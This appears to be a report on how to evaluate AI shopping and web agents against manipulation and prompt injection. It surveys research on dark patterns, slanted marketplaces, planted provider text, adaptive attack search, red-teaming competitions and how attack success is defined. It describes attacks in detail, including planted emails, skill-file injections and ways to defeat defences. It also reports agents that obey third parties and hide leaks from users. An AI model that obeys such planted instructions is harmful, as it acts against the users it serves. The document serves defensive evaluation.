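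A low rate can also mean that an agent is too weak to reach the trap. Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents on four invented websites with 14 deceptive designs that the researchers could switch on and off. With one design switched on, agents fell for it 41 percent of the time on average. The two most susceptible agents, Skyvern and Browser Use, were also among the best at completing tasks. The least susceptible sometimes stalled at a pop-up or failed before reaching the checkout. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that agents often put finishing the task first even when they had noticed the manipulation.

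An agent can complete the user's task and still harm the user, so completion rates alone can miss the harm. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) tested three agents on tasks that required a permission, such as access to photos. Each task offered a narrow option that was sufficient and a broad one that was unnecessary. When the page highlighted and preselected the broad option, the agents still completed 98 to 100 percent of the tasks, but chose the narrow option only 12 to 40 percent of the time. On a neutral page, two of the agents had chosen it 72 and 82 percent of the time. GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the three, had the highest rate on the page that favored the broad option, at 40 percent.

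A marketplace can steer an agent through ordinary commercial practices. Li and colleagues built nine marketplaces and 52 tasks in which exactly one product was best for the user. One version of each marketplace favoured a random set of other products through eight practices, including sponsored slots, biased ranking and charges revealed late. A neutral version had the same products, prices and requests. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6 percent of runs on the neutral sites and 17.3 percent on the slanted ones.

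The researchers also switched on one practice at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason briefly, always bought the best product in the neutral general store. It did so 63 percent of the time with sponsored slots alone, 75 percent with biased ranking alone, 83 percent with late charges alone, and 52 percent with all eight practices together. The scoring treats a slightly worse laptop the same as a terrible one.

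Li and colleagues found that newer models and longer reasoning helped, whereas Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and more reasoning made agents easier to manipulate. The newest OpenAI models that Cuvin and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and o3, and GPT-5 still scored zero in Li and colleagues' slanted store, so the improvement may have begun with later models. With longer reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90 percent in the slanted store. But in a store with 2,112 products, the same model at the same setting scored 90 percent on the neutral site and zero in 50 runs on the slanted one. In all 50 runs, it stopped at the first of 88 pages of results and bought something acceptable.

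Sellers have less power than the marketplace, but they can write product descriptions that appeal to the agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a page of eight products and randomly varied positions, labels, prices and ratings. They then asked another model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, while the best one added 23.6 points. A seller who can edit a listing every day and watch the sales can try many rewrites and keep one that works.

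In the same experiments, a "sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances, from 10 percent to 8 or 9, while an "overall pick" label raised them to between 20 and 43 percent. This is compatible with the harm from sponsored slots in Li and colleagues' store, because Allouah and colleagues estimated the label's effect with position held fixed, and advertisers mostly buy position.

Third parties can also mislead agents with false facts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Some businesses invented awards, made up satisfied customers or spread fear about competitors, and others planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and often sent all of their payments to businesses that planted instructions. But every model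 favoured whichever business made the first offer, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. A restaurant could therefore gain more by replying quickly, without deceiving anyone, than by inventing an award.

### Where persuasion becomes attack

The evaluator has to label every run, including those where the third party did something few would object to, such as replying quickly or describing a product more clearly. The studies above use different norms to do this. Cuvin and colleagues require an intention to deceive and exclude ordinary advertising. Li and colleagues ask only whether the agent bought what was best by the user's stated criteria, and they say a marketplace can fail its customers while working as designed. *Visual Authority Drift* counts any permission beyond what the task needs as a failure. Security tests usually check whether the agent obeyed someone with no right to instruct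 it.

These norms give different verdicts on the same kettle:

| Content | Does it deceive? | Does it instruct the agent? | Is the user worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate description rewritten to appeal to agents | No | No | Only if another kettle was better |
| A 12-dollar warranty, already ticked | Arguably | No | Yes, unless the user wanted it |
| An invented design award | Yes | No | Only if another kettle was better |
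| An order to buy this kettle, which is the best one on sale | No | Yes | No |

An evaluator who counts only instructions will report that the agent passed the first three cases. One who looks only at the outcome will pass the agent on the fourth, although an agent that obeys a harmless order may later obey a harmful one. Intention is the hardest test to apply, because an evaluator can't tell from a log why a shop ticked the box.

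For a claim about what users can expect, the outcome is the most relevant norm, but using it requires a definition of "best". Li and colleagues avoided this problem by designing tasks where one product was best on every preference the user stated. Real requests usually involve a trade-off, and agents may settle it arbitrarily. When the researchers asked for a light laptop with a long battery life, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly chose the lightest of the laptops it had inspected. When they mentioned battery life first, it mostly chose the one with the longest battery life. No seller had manipulated anything, so an evaluator without a neutral version of the page could have mistaken the agent's own habit for an effect of the listing.

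Even the neutral page has to list some product first, so the evaluator must choose an order. Shuffling it between runs is a reasonable default. The evaluator should write down the norm and the neutral page before the test, and record deception, obedience and the user's loss separately, so that readers who prefer another norm can rescore the results.

### When a provider recruits the agent

An instruction can also work through persuasion. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., October 2026) considers an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions. A company whose product is among the options controls only the text about that product. It knows nothing about the user and gains no new permissions. But the assistant can see the user's notes and preferences, so the company writes text instructing the assistant to use them.

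The planted text contains three general directions: keep the product in focus, connect it to what the user needs, and offer help with the next step. The company can write them once and use them on every user, because the assistant fills in the personal details.

The researchers wrote 36 families of tasks about shopping, travel, software and office decisions, and used 24 of them for the test. Each of the 24 had two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, making 144 cases, and each case offered three products. GPT-5 played the assistant, and six other language model set-ups, one of them also GPT-5, played the user. The main measure was how often the simulated user explicitly approved the company's product, not counting cases where the user only showed interest.

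| Assistant environment | Approval with neutral text | Approval with planted text | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Approval rose in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user. The personal connection had the largest effect. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, approval was 12 percent with neutral text, 44 percent when the text only kept the product in focus, and 80 percent when it also called for a personal connection. Replacing the personal connection with the offer of help gave 34 percent, and using all three directions gave 88 percent.

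To test whether length alone made proposals more convincing, Wang and colleagues showed saved proposals to the simulated users again. Users accepted 56 percent of the proposals without a personal connection, and doubling the length of those proposals raised acceptance only to 60 percent. They accepted 91 percent of the proposals that correctly matched the product to the user. They rejected every proposal that described the wrong configuration, regardless of length.

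Part of the gain in PARE may have come from the assistant serving the user better. With neutral text, it almost never connected the product to the user's notes. The planted text made it draw that useful connection, but only for one company's product. In ProPerSim, which supplies the user's history automatically, asking for a personal connection added only 5 points. An assistant that already personalizes its advice for every product might be harder to steer this way. Testing this would require a version in which the assistant personalizes all three options.

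A smaller experiment allowed up to five exchanges over requests such as joining an event or accepting unpaid work. With the planted text, the assistant promoted the provider's goal in 92 percent of conversations, up from 32 percent without it. Full approval rose from two of the 25 tasks to six (8 to 24 percent). The users were simulated and the tasks invented, and in the main experiment the product always met the user's core requirements. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often real people would agree.

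Planted text that persuades a shopping agent exposes a weakness in asking users to approve purchases. The agent stays within its permissions, and the facts in its proposal can all be true. A spending limit won't stop the sale, and the user who is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes hears the argument from an agent they trust. An evaluator of a shopping agent that asks before paying should therefore record what users approve and what they would have approved without the planted text.

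### How strong the attacker should be

Researchers disagree about how much power to give the attacker. In the shopping benchmark *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang and colleagues limit the attacker to reviews, ratings and sellers' own product information. They argue that testing with an attacker who can rewrite the developer's instructions "measures a threat surface that no real reviewer or seller commands". Evtimov and colleagues similarly object to tests in which the attacker controls the whole page, because high attack success rates in these tests may lead a developer to spend money on unrealistic threats or dismiss the results altogether.

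Syros and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, testing agents against attackers who are too weak. Many tests use fixed attack texts in places that a researcher picked by hand. An agent can pass such a test and be released without its developer knowing how it handles an attacker who tries harder.

The two complaints concern different lines of the form. Syros and colleagues also limit where the attacker can write, but they allow the attacker to study the agent beforehand and learn from failures. For most release decisions, it is sensible to set strict limits on where the attacker can write while assuming the attacker knows a lot about the agent and can try many times. A shop's software limits what a reviewer can edit, but nothing comparable stops the reviewer from practising on a copy of the agent, and extra attempts take less effort as AI models take over the writing.

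A stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, so the worst-case loss can only stay the same or rise as the attacker gets stronger. An agent that withstands every attack from someone who controls the whole page will therefore also withstand someone who can only post a review on it. An agent that fails against the stronger attacker may still withstand the reviewer. In practice, test results showing that an agent withstands an attacker need caution, because failing to find a successful attack does not prove that none exists.

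The right strength therefore depends on the decision:

| Decision | Attacker to assume |
|---|---|
| Whether to release the agent at the twenty shops | Reviewers, sellers and advertisers with their real access, a copy of the agent and weeks to practise |
| Which of two safeguards to install | Someone who knows how each safeguard works and attacks each separately |
| Whether the agent may pay without asking | Someone who can make it do anything its software permits |
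| Whether a shop should check reviews before publishing them | A reviewer only |
| Whether to trust a marketplace's ranking | The site owner, using legal commercial practices |

When deciding whether to allow payments, the evaluator can calculate the damage an attack could do from the agent's permissions and the card's limits, without searching for persuasive text. If that damage is tolerable, the developer can allow payments even though some attacks will succeed. If the agent could also change the delivery address, the calculation would have to include every parcel it could send to a stranger.

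## Producing attacks strong enough to be informative

Suppose the evaluator tests the shopping agent against a dishonest reviewer who has three accounts and a copy of the agent to practise on. If the reviews written for this test are much weaker than those a motivated seller would write, the agent's resistance to them is little evidence that it would resist a real attack.

A static test uses attack text that is fixed before anyone sees how the agent being tested responds, while an adaptive test lets an attacker revise the text after seeing how the agent or its safeguards react. The table lists five sources of attacks, from least to most effort.

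| Source of attacks | Feedback to the attacker | Main cost | What it shows if the agent never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | None | One run per text | The agent resists these texts, which its developer may have used in training |
| Hand-written templates | None, unless the writer revises them | The writer's time | The agent resists one writer's ideas |
| Automated search | The agent's response to each attempt | Tens or hundreds of runs per scenario | The agent resists this search method within its budget |
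| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | The same, with lessons carried over between scenarios | Many more runs, plus training a model | The agent resists the best attacks this attacker learned to write |
| Paid human competition | The agent's response, plus people's own judgement | Prizes, a platform and several weeks | Many people with different ideas failed in the time available |

### What fixed collections miss

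In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences to measure how much static tests miss. Some of these defences retrain the model or change its prompt. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90 percent for most of them.

They tested eight of the defences on scenarios from AgentDojo, a suite of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks. The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack text with an automated search of up to 800 attempts per scenario. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, PIGuard detects planted instructions, and Meta SecAlign is a model trained to ignore them.

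| Model and added defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, none | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time even without an added defence, so it could not show whether Spotlighting helped. The search showed a difference of 28 percentage points.

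Fixed collections of attacks are still useful for checking that a new version of an agent has not become more vulnerable to them. If an old, widely known attack works, the developer has a fault to fix.

### Hand-written templates

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, June 2026) tested whether attack techniques from recent papers, rewritten by hand, still worked on newer models. Saban is affiliated with the evaluation company Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley. The audit used 56 templates and eight imitation websites, including a shop, a bank and an email service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 followed none of the planted instructions in 140 runs of multi-step tasks.

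Sonnet 4.6 also resisted in 24 runs with different developer prompts, one of which told the agent to follow any instructions it saw on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training rather than from a protective prompt.

The audit covers 793 runs, but 564 of them were single-step tests on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. About 6.5 percent of the attacks in those tests worked, nearly all by persuading the agent that its task was already finished. The counts for the newer models imply that four of the 140 runs contained no attack.

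Saban left a banking task out of the 140 because its stored answer was out of date. On that task, each of the two newer models had once stopped early after reading a false notice that the work was done. The outdated answer affects whether the agent gets credit for the user's task, not whether it obeyed the notice, so Saban's other reported result, two successful attacks in 158 runs, is arguably fairer.

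The same two models did much worse as coding agents. Saban put harmful steps into "skill files", instruction documents that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. The best method worked on Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 runs, and another worked on GPT-5.4 in 79 of 100. The other two methods that Saban tried on Sonnet 4.6 failed in all 80 runs, so an evaluator who had tried only those two would have reported a success rate of zero.

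Saban infers that developers have trained models against attacks in web pages much more than against attacks in skill files. That may be right, but the two kinds of text also differ in authority. An agent is supposed to follow a skill file and to treat a product review as information. Saban replies that in both cases a stranger is trying to override an honest user's harmless request. Still, an agent can ignore every instruction in a review more easily than every instruction in a skill file. Either way, a good result on web pages does not show that a shopping agent would resist attacks in other text it might load, such as instructions for a shop's plug-in.

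In the audit, Saban also examines whether outsiders could repeat six earlier studies of attacks, and reports that four cannot be reproduced exactly because each combined a retired target model with unreleased attack text. That count seems too high. The audit's table lists only WASP's target model as unavailable without qualification, and Syros and colleagues, who wrote one of the six studies, have released the software that generates their attacks. A narrower criticism is justified, because none of the six studies released all of its attack text. Saban's templates are approximations based on the papers' descriptions, so their failure does not show that the original texts would fail.

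### Search with feedback

The search by Nasr and colleagues uses three language models. The first proposes several attack texts after reading earlier attempts. Software plants each text in the data that the second model, the agent, will read, and then runs the agent. The third model comments on what happened and scores each attempt from 1 to 10. The software keeps the most promising texts, which the first model tries to improve in the next round.

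The graded score matters because it can show which failed attacks came close. With only a record of success or failure, the search has no way to pick which failed attacks to improve, and the researchers say it is essentially random until the first success.

Saban's small search had this weakness. For each of ten combinations of task and template, a program added random word fragments to the template and made up to five attempts. It kept a version only if it scored higher than the last, but the score was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every attempt scored 0. The search used 100 runs across the two models and cost about 10 dollars. Saban acknowledges that a stronger search might succeed, but also argues that either result would have supported the paper's main explanation, that machine-optimized wording accounts for the high success rates in earlier studies. If so, the search could not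 test that explanation.

On the web, an attacker also has to decide where to put the text. MUZZLE, a system built by Syros and colleagues, searches for both the place and the wording. It first runs the agent on an ordinary task and ranks the parts of each page by how noticeable they are to the agent and how easily an attacker could use them. It then puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked part, observes how the agent reacts, and writes the attack text based on that reaction. If the attack fails, MUZZLE analyzes the failure and tries other wording or another place.

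MUZZLE found 44 attacks on four web applications. Three of them crossed from one application to another, and a tester who examines each page separately would probably miss those. Each attack gives a developer something to fix, though the total is not a success rate.

A search for attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats planted text as the cause. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacking model had no information about MELON. Once the researchers described the defence to the attacking model, it quickly found text that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

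Nasr and colleagues did not attack defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because most attacks in their scenarios could not succeed against such defences.

### How one test found zero and another 92 percent

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict Saban's. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, has 360 pages with misleading pop-ups, half for agents that see only screenshots and half for agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. A language model revised the pop-ups against each defence, with at most ten tries per page, including the original version. The attacks succeeded in about 92 percent of runs, averaged over 10 defences for the screenshot-only agents and 11 for the agents that also get the list.

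| | Saban | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model |
| Attacker controls | Text, pop-ups and form elements on imitation sites | A pop-up and the page its button opens |
| Typical request | Follow an instruction that is not part of the user's task | Click an ordinary-looking button whose destination is hidden |
| Revision after failure | None in the main test | Up to nine revisions |
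| Success | The agent carries out the planted instruction | The agent requests a file, types into a false sign-in form or grants a permission |
| Result | 0 of 140 runs | About 92% of runs |

Revision explains only a small part of the difference. With no defence, the unrevised pages succeeded in 89 percent of runs when the agent had the list of page elements and in 92 percent when it had only screenshots. Averaged over the defences, revision raised the success rate from about 81 to 92 percent with the list and from about 78 to 92 percent with only screenshots. It helped most against the few defences that had worked. For agents with the list, revision raised the success rate against SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, from 16 to 81 percent.

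The choice of agent explains much more. Both studies also used pop-ups from VPI-Bench, an older test whose pop-ups openly state what the attacker wants. Saban's two models began to follow these in 1 of 30 runs. Zhang and colleagues' small model, given the list of page elements and no defence, tried to follow them in 99 percent of runs. The two teams displayed and judged the pop-ups differently, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

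The new pages also seem to leave the agent few alternatives, since each shows a picture of a real site's home page behind a pop-up with a single button. A stronger model might click the button too, because real sites also prompt visitors to sign in or prove that they are human, but neither study tested a stronger model on these pages. Zhang and colleagues did test the successful pages on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, and average success ranged from 84 to 95 percent.

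The rule for counting a success matters less here. It is lenient for downloads, a third of the pages, where one click that requests a file counts as a compromise. But against agents that worked from screenshots, the revised pages succeeded between 90 and 94 percent of the time for downloads, sign-in forms and permissions alike.

These results suggest that Saban's zero applies to strong models facing unrevised text, and the 92 percent to small models facing plausible pop-ups. Running the AdaptiveVPI pages against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with revisions, would show how much of the difference is due to the models. Neither figure can replace a test of the model that the shopping agent uses.

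Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their attack pages, and the compromise rate fell to zero. They compared this with the results for the unrevised pages and do not report a new search for attacks against the retrained detector, so the zero itself comes from a static test. The detector also raised false alarms on 39 to 77 percent of harmless versions of the same pop-ups.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

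In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for success. An attacker model trained this way can use what it learned in one scenario to make a better first attempt at the next, whereas a search usually starts over for each scenario.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model built to attack the company's browser agent, Atlas, in testing. While working on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the actions and private reasoning Atlas would produce in response. The model can revise and resend the draft several times before submitting a final version. Since outsiders cannot see Atlas's private reasoning, OpenAI expects its attacker to find weaknesses before they do.

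In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. According to OpenAI, the attacker could produce harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that the company's human testers had not found. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it in December 2025.

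The company published no success rate, number of attempts or cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new version improved. If the same attacker now fails, the agent may have become harder to mislead in general, or it may have learned to resist only that attacker's methods. A developer who trains an agent this way should keep a separate attacker for testing, as the evaluator of the shopping agent hides some shops from the agent's developers.

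Nasr and colleagues also trained attackers, and they noticed two problems that evaluators should watch for. The attacker made almost no progress against the Data Sentinel defence at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved them rapidly. Stopping early would have made the defence look strong. Against the StruQ defence, an attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing anything about the defence. The researchers therefore checked successful attacks by hand.

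### Paid human competitions

Public competitions bring in people with different skills and ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of an early large competition, held from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. The British and American government AI institutes coordinated the judging. Participants made every model produce every kind of behaviour the competition targeted, although many of their attacks were direct messages to the agent rather than text planted by a third party.

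Nasr and colleagues held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and compared its results with their automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both covered, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison is between the combined efforts of as many as 500 people and one run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

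A success rate per attempt also depends on what participants are rewarded for. In that competition, 29 percent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with no defence and 44 percent succeeded with Spotlighting. The organizers paid 200 dollars for the shortest successful text in each challenge, so someone who found a working attack had a reason to submit many shorter versions, which could easily have raised the rate. Spotlighting itself probably did not make the model that much more vulnerable.

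*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported a competition devoted to planted text in March 2026. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. Prizes totaled $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per success, not counting the cost of running the models and the platform.

The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal this to the user in its final answer. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real reviewer would rarely know. But they could plant text in only one place and could not continue the attack after the agent replied. The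 organizers had also asked for the vendors' extra filters to be turned off, so the results apply to the models and not to finished products.

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios included in the main results, while Opus 4.5 failed in 13. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, about 320 per scenario on average, so its lack of failures in the other 24 scenarios is much stronger evidence than five unsuccessful attempts would be. But participants chose which scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so some scenarios may have received little skilled attention. Only eight of the competition's 41 scenarios involved an agent using a graphical interface, so the results are weaker evidence about web agents than the total number of attempts suggests.

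### Reusing attacks on other models

An evaluator can save effort by finding attacks on one model and trying them on another. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the 13 models from the competition and two others. They left out attacks that needed images when a model could not process images.

Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1 percent of the time. The 2025 competition showed the same pattern, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

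If the shopping agent uses a strong model, the evaluator will learn almost nothing when attacks collected on a weak model fail against it. It makes more sense to search for attacks on the strongest similar model available, then run a new search on the agent itself. The transfer rates for Opus 4.5 are less certain than the others because they rest on only 44 attacks. Participants could also develop an attack on one model and adapt it for another, which may have inflated the measured transfer rates.

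Transfer also helps real attackers. A dishonest reviewer can practise on another agent without sending any requests to the shopping agent's developer, so the developer cannot rely on noticing suspicious tests in its logs.

### Why the original targets look worse

When an evaluator reuses attacks, the models that people attacked while collecting them are at a disadvantage compared with newer models. Some of the attacks were included because they beat those earlier models.

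In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 percent of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, 16 percent of the time. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose all 344 worked again. Leaving them out would then give

(0.45 × 2,679 − 344) / (2,679 − 344) = 37%

This is still more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's rate, so the newer model seems to resist these attacks better. But nobody had spent three weeks looking for Gemini 3 Pro's own weaknesses, and we can't know from the reruns what such a search would have found.

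The attacks that originally beat a strong model can account for a large share of its failures when attacks are rerun. Opus 4.5 failed in 2.5 percent of the reruns, or about 67 times. At least 22 of those failures came from the 44 attacks that had originally beaten it. Without those 44 attacks, its failure rate would be at most about 1.7 percent.

Joining a live competition late can instead make a model look worse than it should. The organizers of the 2025 event warned that this might have happened to OpenAI's o3, which they added near the end. By then, participants had presumably learned which attacks worked. An evaluator comparing two versions of the shopping agent should therefore run a new search of the same size against each.

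### When to stop searching

With a stopping rule, the evaluator decides in advance when to give up on a scenario. Without one, a developer can stop before any attack has succeeded, and a researcher who wants a striking finding can continue until one does.

Zhang and colleagues stopped work on a page as soon as an attack succeeded or after ten tries. They then tested the chosen version in three new runs and reported only those results. The new runs are necessary because a first success may be luck. If a review misleads the agent in 10 percent of runs, it has a 65 percent chance of working at least once in ten tries. Many winning attacks in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues also failed when the researchers tried them again on the same model.

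The number of attempts should depend on how small a weakness the evaluator needs to find. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, the overall rate for Opus 4.5 in that competition, and that attempts are independent:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 600 | 95% |

Saban's small search made 50 attempts against each model. At this success rate, 50 attempts would find nothing 78 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a good search learns from its failures, and some scenarios are much harder than others. The table is still useful for checking whether a planned search is far too small.

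The evaluator can also track whether the search is still making progress. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped breaking new scenarios after 100 to 200 attempts, and they suggest that several parallel searches might do better than one long one. In the competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. These findings are compatible, because participants can keep producing variants of an attack that works after they have stopped breaking new scenarios. When deciding whether to stop, the evaluator should therefore count newly broken scenarios rather than successful attacks.

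For the shopping agent's 200 scenarios, a reasonable rule would be to run two independent searches per scenario, with 100 attempts each. When a review succeeds, the evaluator ends that scenario's search and tests the review in ten new runs. If more than 5% of scenarios first break during the last 50 attempts, the evaluator doubles the budget, because the search is still finding new weaknesses.

Saban reports spending 10 to 50 cents on each run with a frontier model. At that price, the full search of 40,000 attempts would cost $4,000 to $20,000. A seller who wants to promote one kettle needs to search only one scenario, which would cost $20 to $100.

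## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An evaluator who plans to stop searching once a review "succeeds" has to define success first. Suppose a dishonest reviewer wants the user's home address and writes a review that points to a delivery calculator on another website. In one run, the shopping agent reads the review, opens the calculator, types in the user's address, submits it, buys the right kettle and tells the user only about the purchase. Most attacks will stop somewhere earlier, and the score depends on which stage the evaluator counts. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 runs:

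| Stage | Runs that reach it | Share of all runs | Share of runs in which the agent saw the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the review | 800 | 80% | 100% |
| The agent leaves its task to follow the review | 240 | 24% | 30% |
| The agent types something into the reviewer's page | 120 | 12% | 15% |
| The reviewer receives the address | 60 | 6% | 7.5% |
| The agent also fails to tell the user | 54 | 5.4% | 6.75% |

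The same runs could give an attack success rate of 24 percent or 5.4 percent, depending on which stage of the attack counts as success. A developer looking for weaknesses should measure the early stages, which occur often enough to compare two versions of an agent. A claim about harm should count only the runs in which the reviewer received the address. Some benchmarks report results for several stages, as Zhang and colleagues do with three levels for their pop-ups. The paid competition of March 2026 usually also required the attack to be hidden from the user. That requirement lowers the figure by excluding leaks that the agent reports, even though the user can't undo them.

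An agent may also undo the harm before it finishes. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the attacker's intended change to a website ever happened and whether it remains at the end, and counts only lasting changes as successes. That makes sense for an unwanted item in the basket, which the agent can remove, but not for an address the agent has already sent.

The attacker's goal matters as much as the stage. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with up to 64 attack attempts per task. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41 percent of tasks where the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, and on 8 percent of tasks where the agent had to change something in its environment. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81 and 29 percent. A single average for either model depends mostly on how many goals of each kind the researchers included.

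### Diverted agents that don't finish

WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, is the clearest case of a gap between stages. It runs agents on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site that hosts software projects. The attacker has an ordinary account and can open an issue or write a post or comment, but cannot change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments. The attacker has 21 possible goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the user's account, and the researchers confirmed that each was achievable on the copies. They paired each goal with two easy user tasks, such as upvoting a post, and wrote the attack in two ways, which gives 84 cases.

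GPT-4o read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. A short program then checked the final state of the site to see whether the attacker had achieved their goal. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model, harness and defence, and the table gives the range for each model.

| Model | Combinations | Attack diverted the agent | Agent completed the attacker's goal | Agent completed the user's task |
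|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 33.3–53.6% | 0–2.4% | 29.8–77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 16.7–42.9% | 0–3.6% | 69.0–86.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 2 | 58.3–85.7% | 15.5–16.7% | 66.7–70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 2 | 51.2–58.3% | 2.4–6.0% | 56.0–59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2 | 50.0–53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7–71.4% |

Which attack looks worse can depend on whether success means diverting the agent or achieving the attacker's goal. One version of each attack stated the instruction in the post, and the other hid it in the address of a link. In o1's more vulnerable set-up, the link version diverted the agent in 41 of 42 cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 4. The plain version diverted the agent in 31 cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 10.

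Later papers have quoted the diversion figures as attack success rates. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives 16 to 86 percent for WASP. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives "up to 97.6%", which matches o1's diversion rate for the link version alone. Agents completed no more than 17 percent of the attackers' goals in any of the 13 combinations, but a reader of either paper could easily think that they nearly always did what the attacker wanted.

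WASP's attacker is stronger than a real one in one respect, because the planted text names the user's task. When the text was generic, the diversion rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell from 50 to 32 percent. For the shopping agent, it is fair to assume the attacker knows the task, since a reviewer can guess that anyone reading about a kettle may want to buy it.

### When an agent is too weak to do harm

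To find out why so few diverted agents finished the attacker's task, Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task and all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after reading the attack served the attacker. Sometimes it then went back to the user's task, but often it became confused and clicked on unrelated things while its reasoning still described the attacker's goal. The researchers call this kind of failure "security by incompetence".

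The problem is easier to see if the success rate is split into three parts:

share of runs that succeed = share that see the attack × share of those diverted × share of those that finish

WASP starts each agent on the attacked page, so the probability of reaching the attack is 1. In its more vulnerable set-up, o1 was diverted from the user's task in 72 of 84 cases and finished the attacker's task in 14 of those 72, or 19 percent. If the same attack diverted a more capable agent just as often, but that agent finished the attacker's task in 90 percent of those cases, the overall success rate would rise from 17 to 77 percent.

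An agent can also get a perfect security score because it isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's goal. In one set-up, GPT-4o-mini never completed an attacker's goal, although attacks diverted it in 45 cases. It completed the user's task in only 25 of 84 cases, even though those tasks were chosen to be easy.

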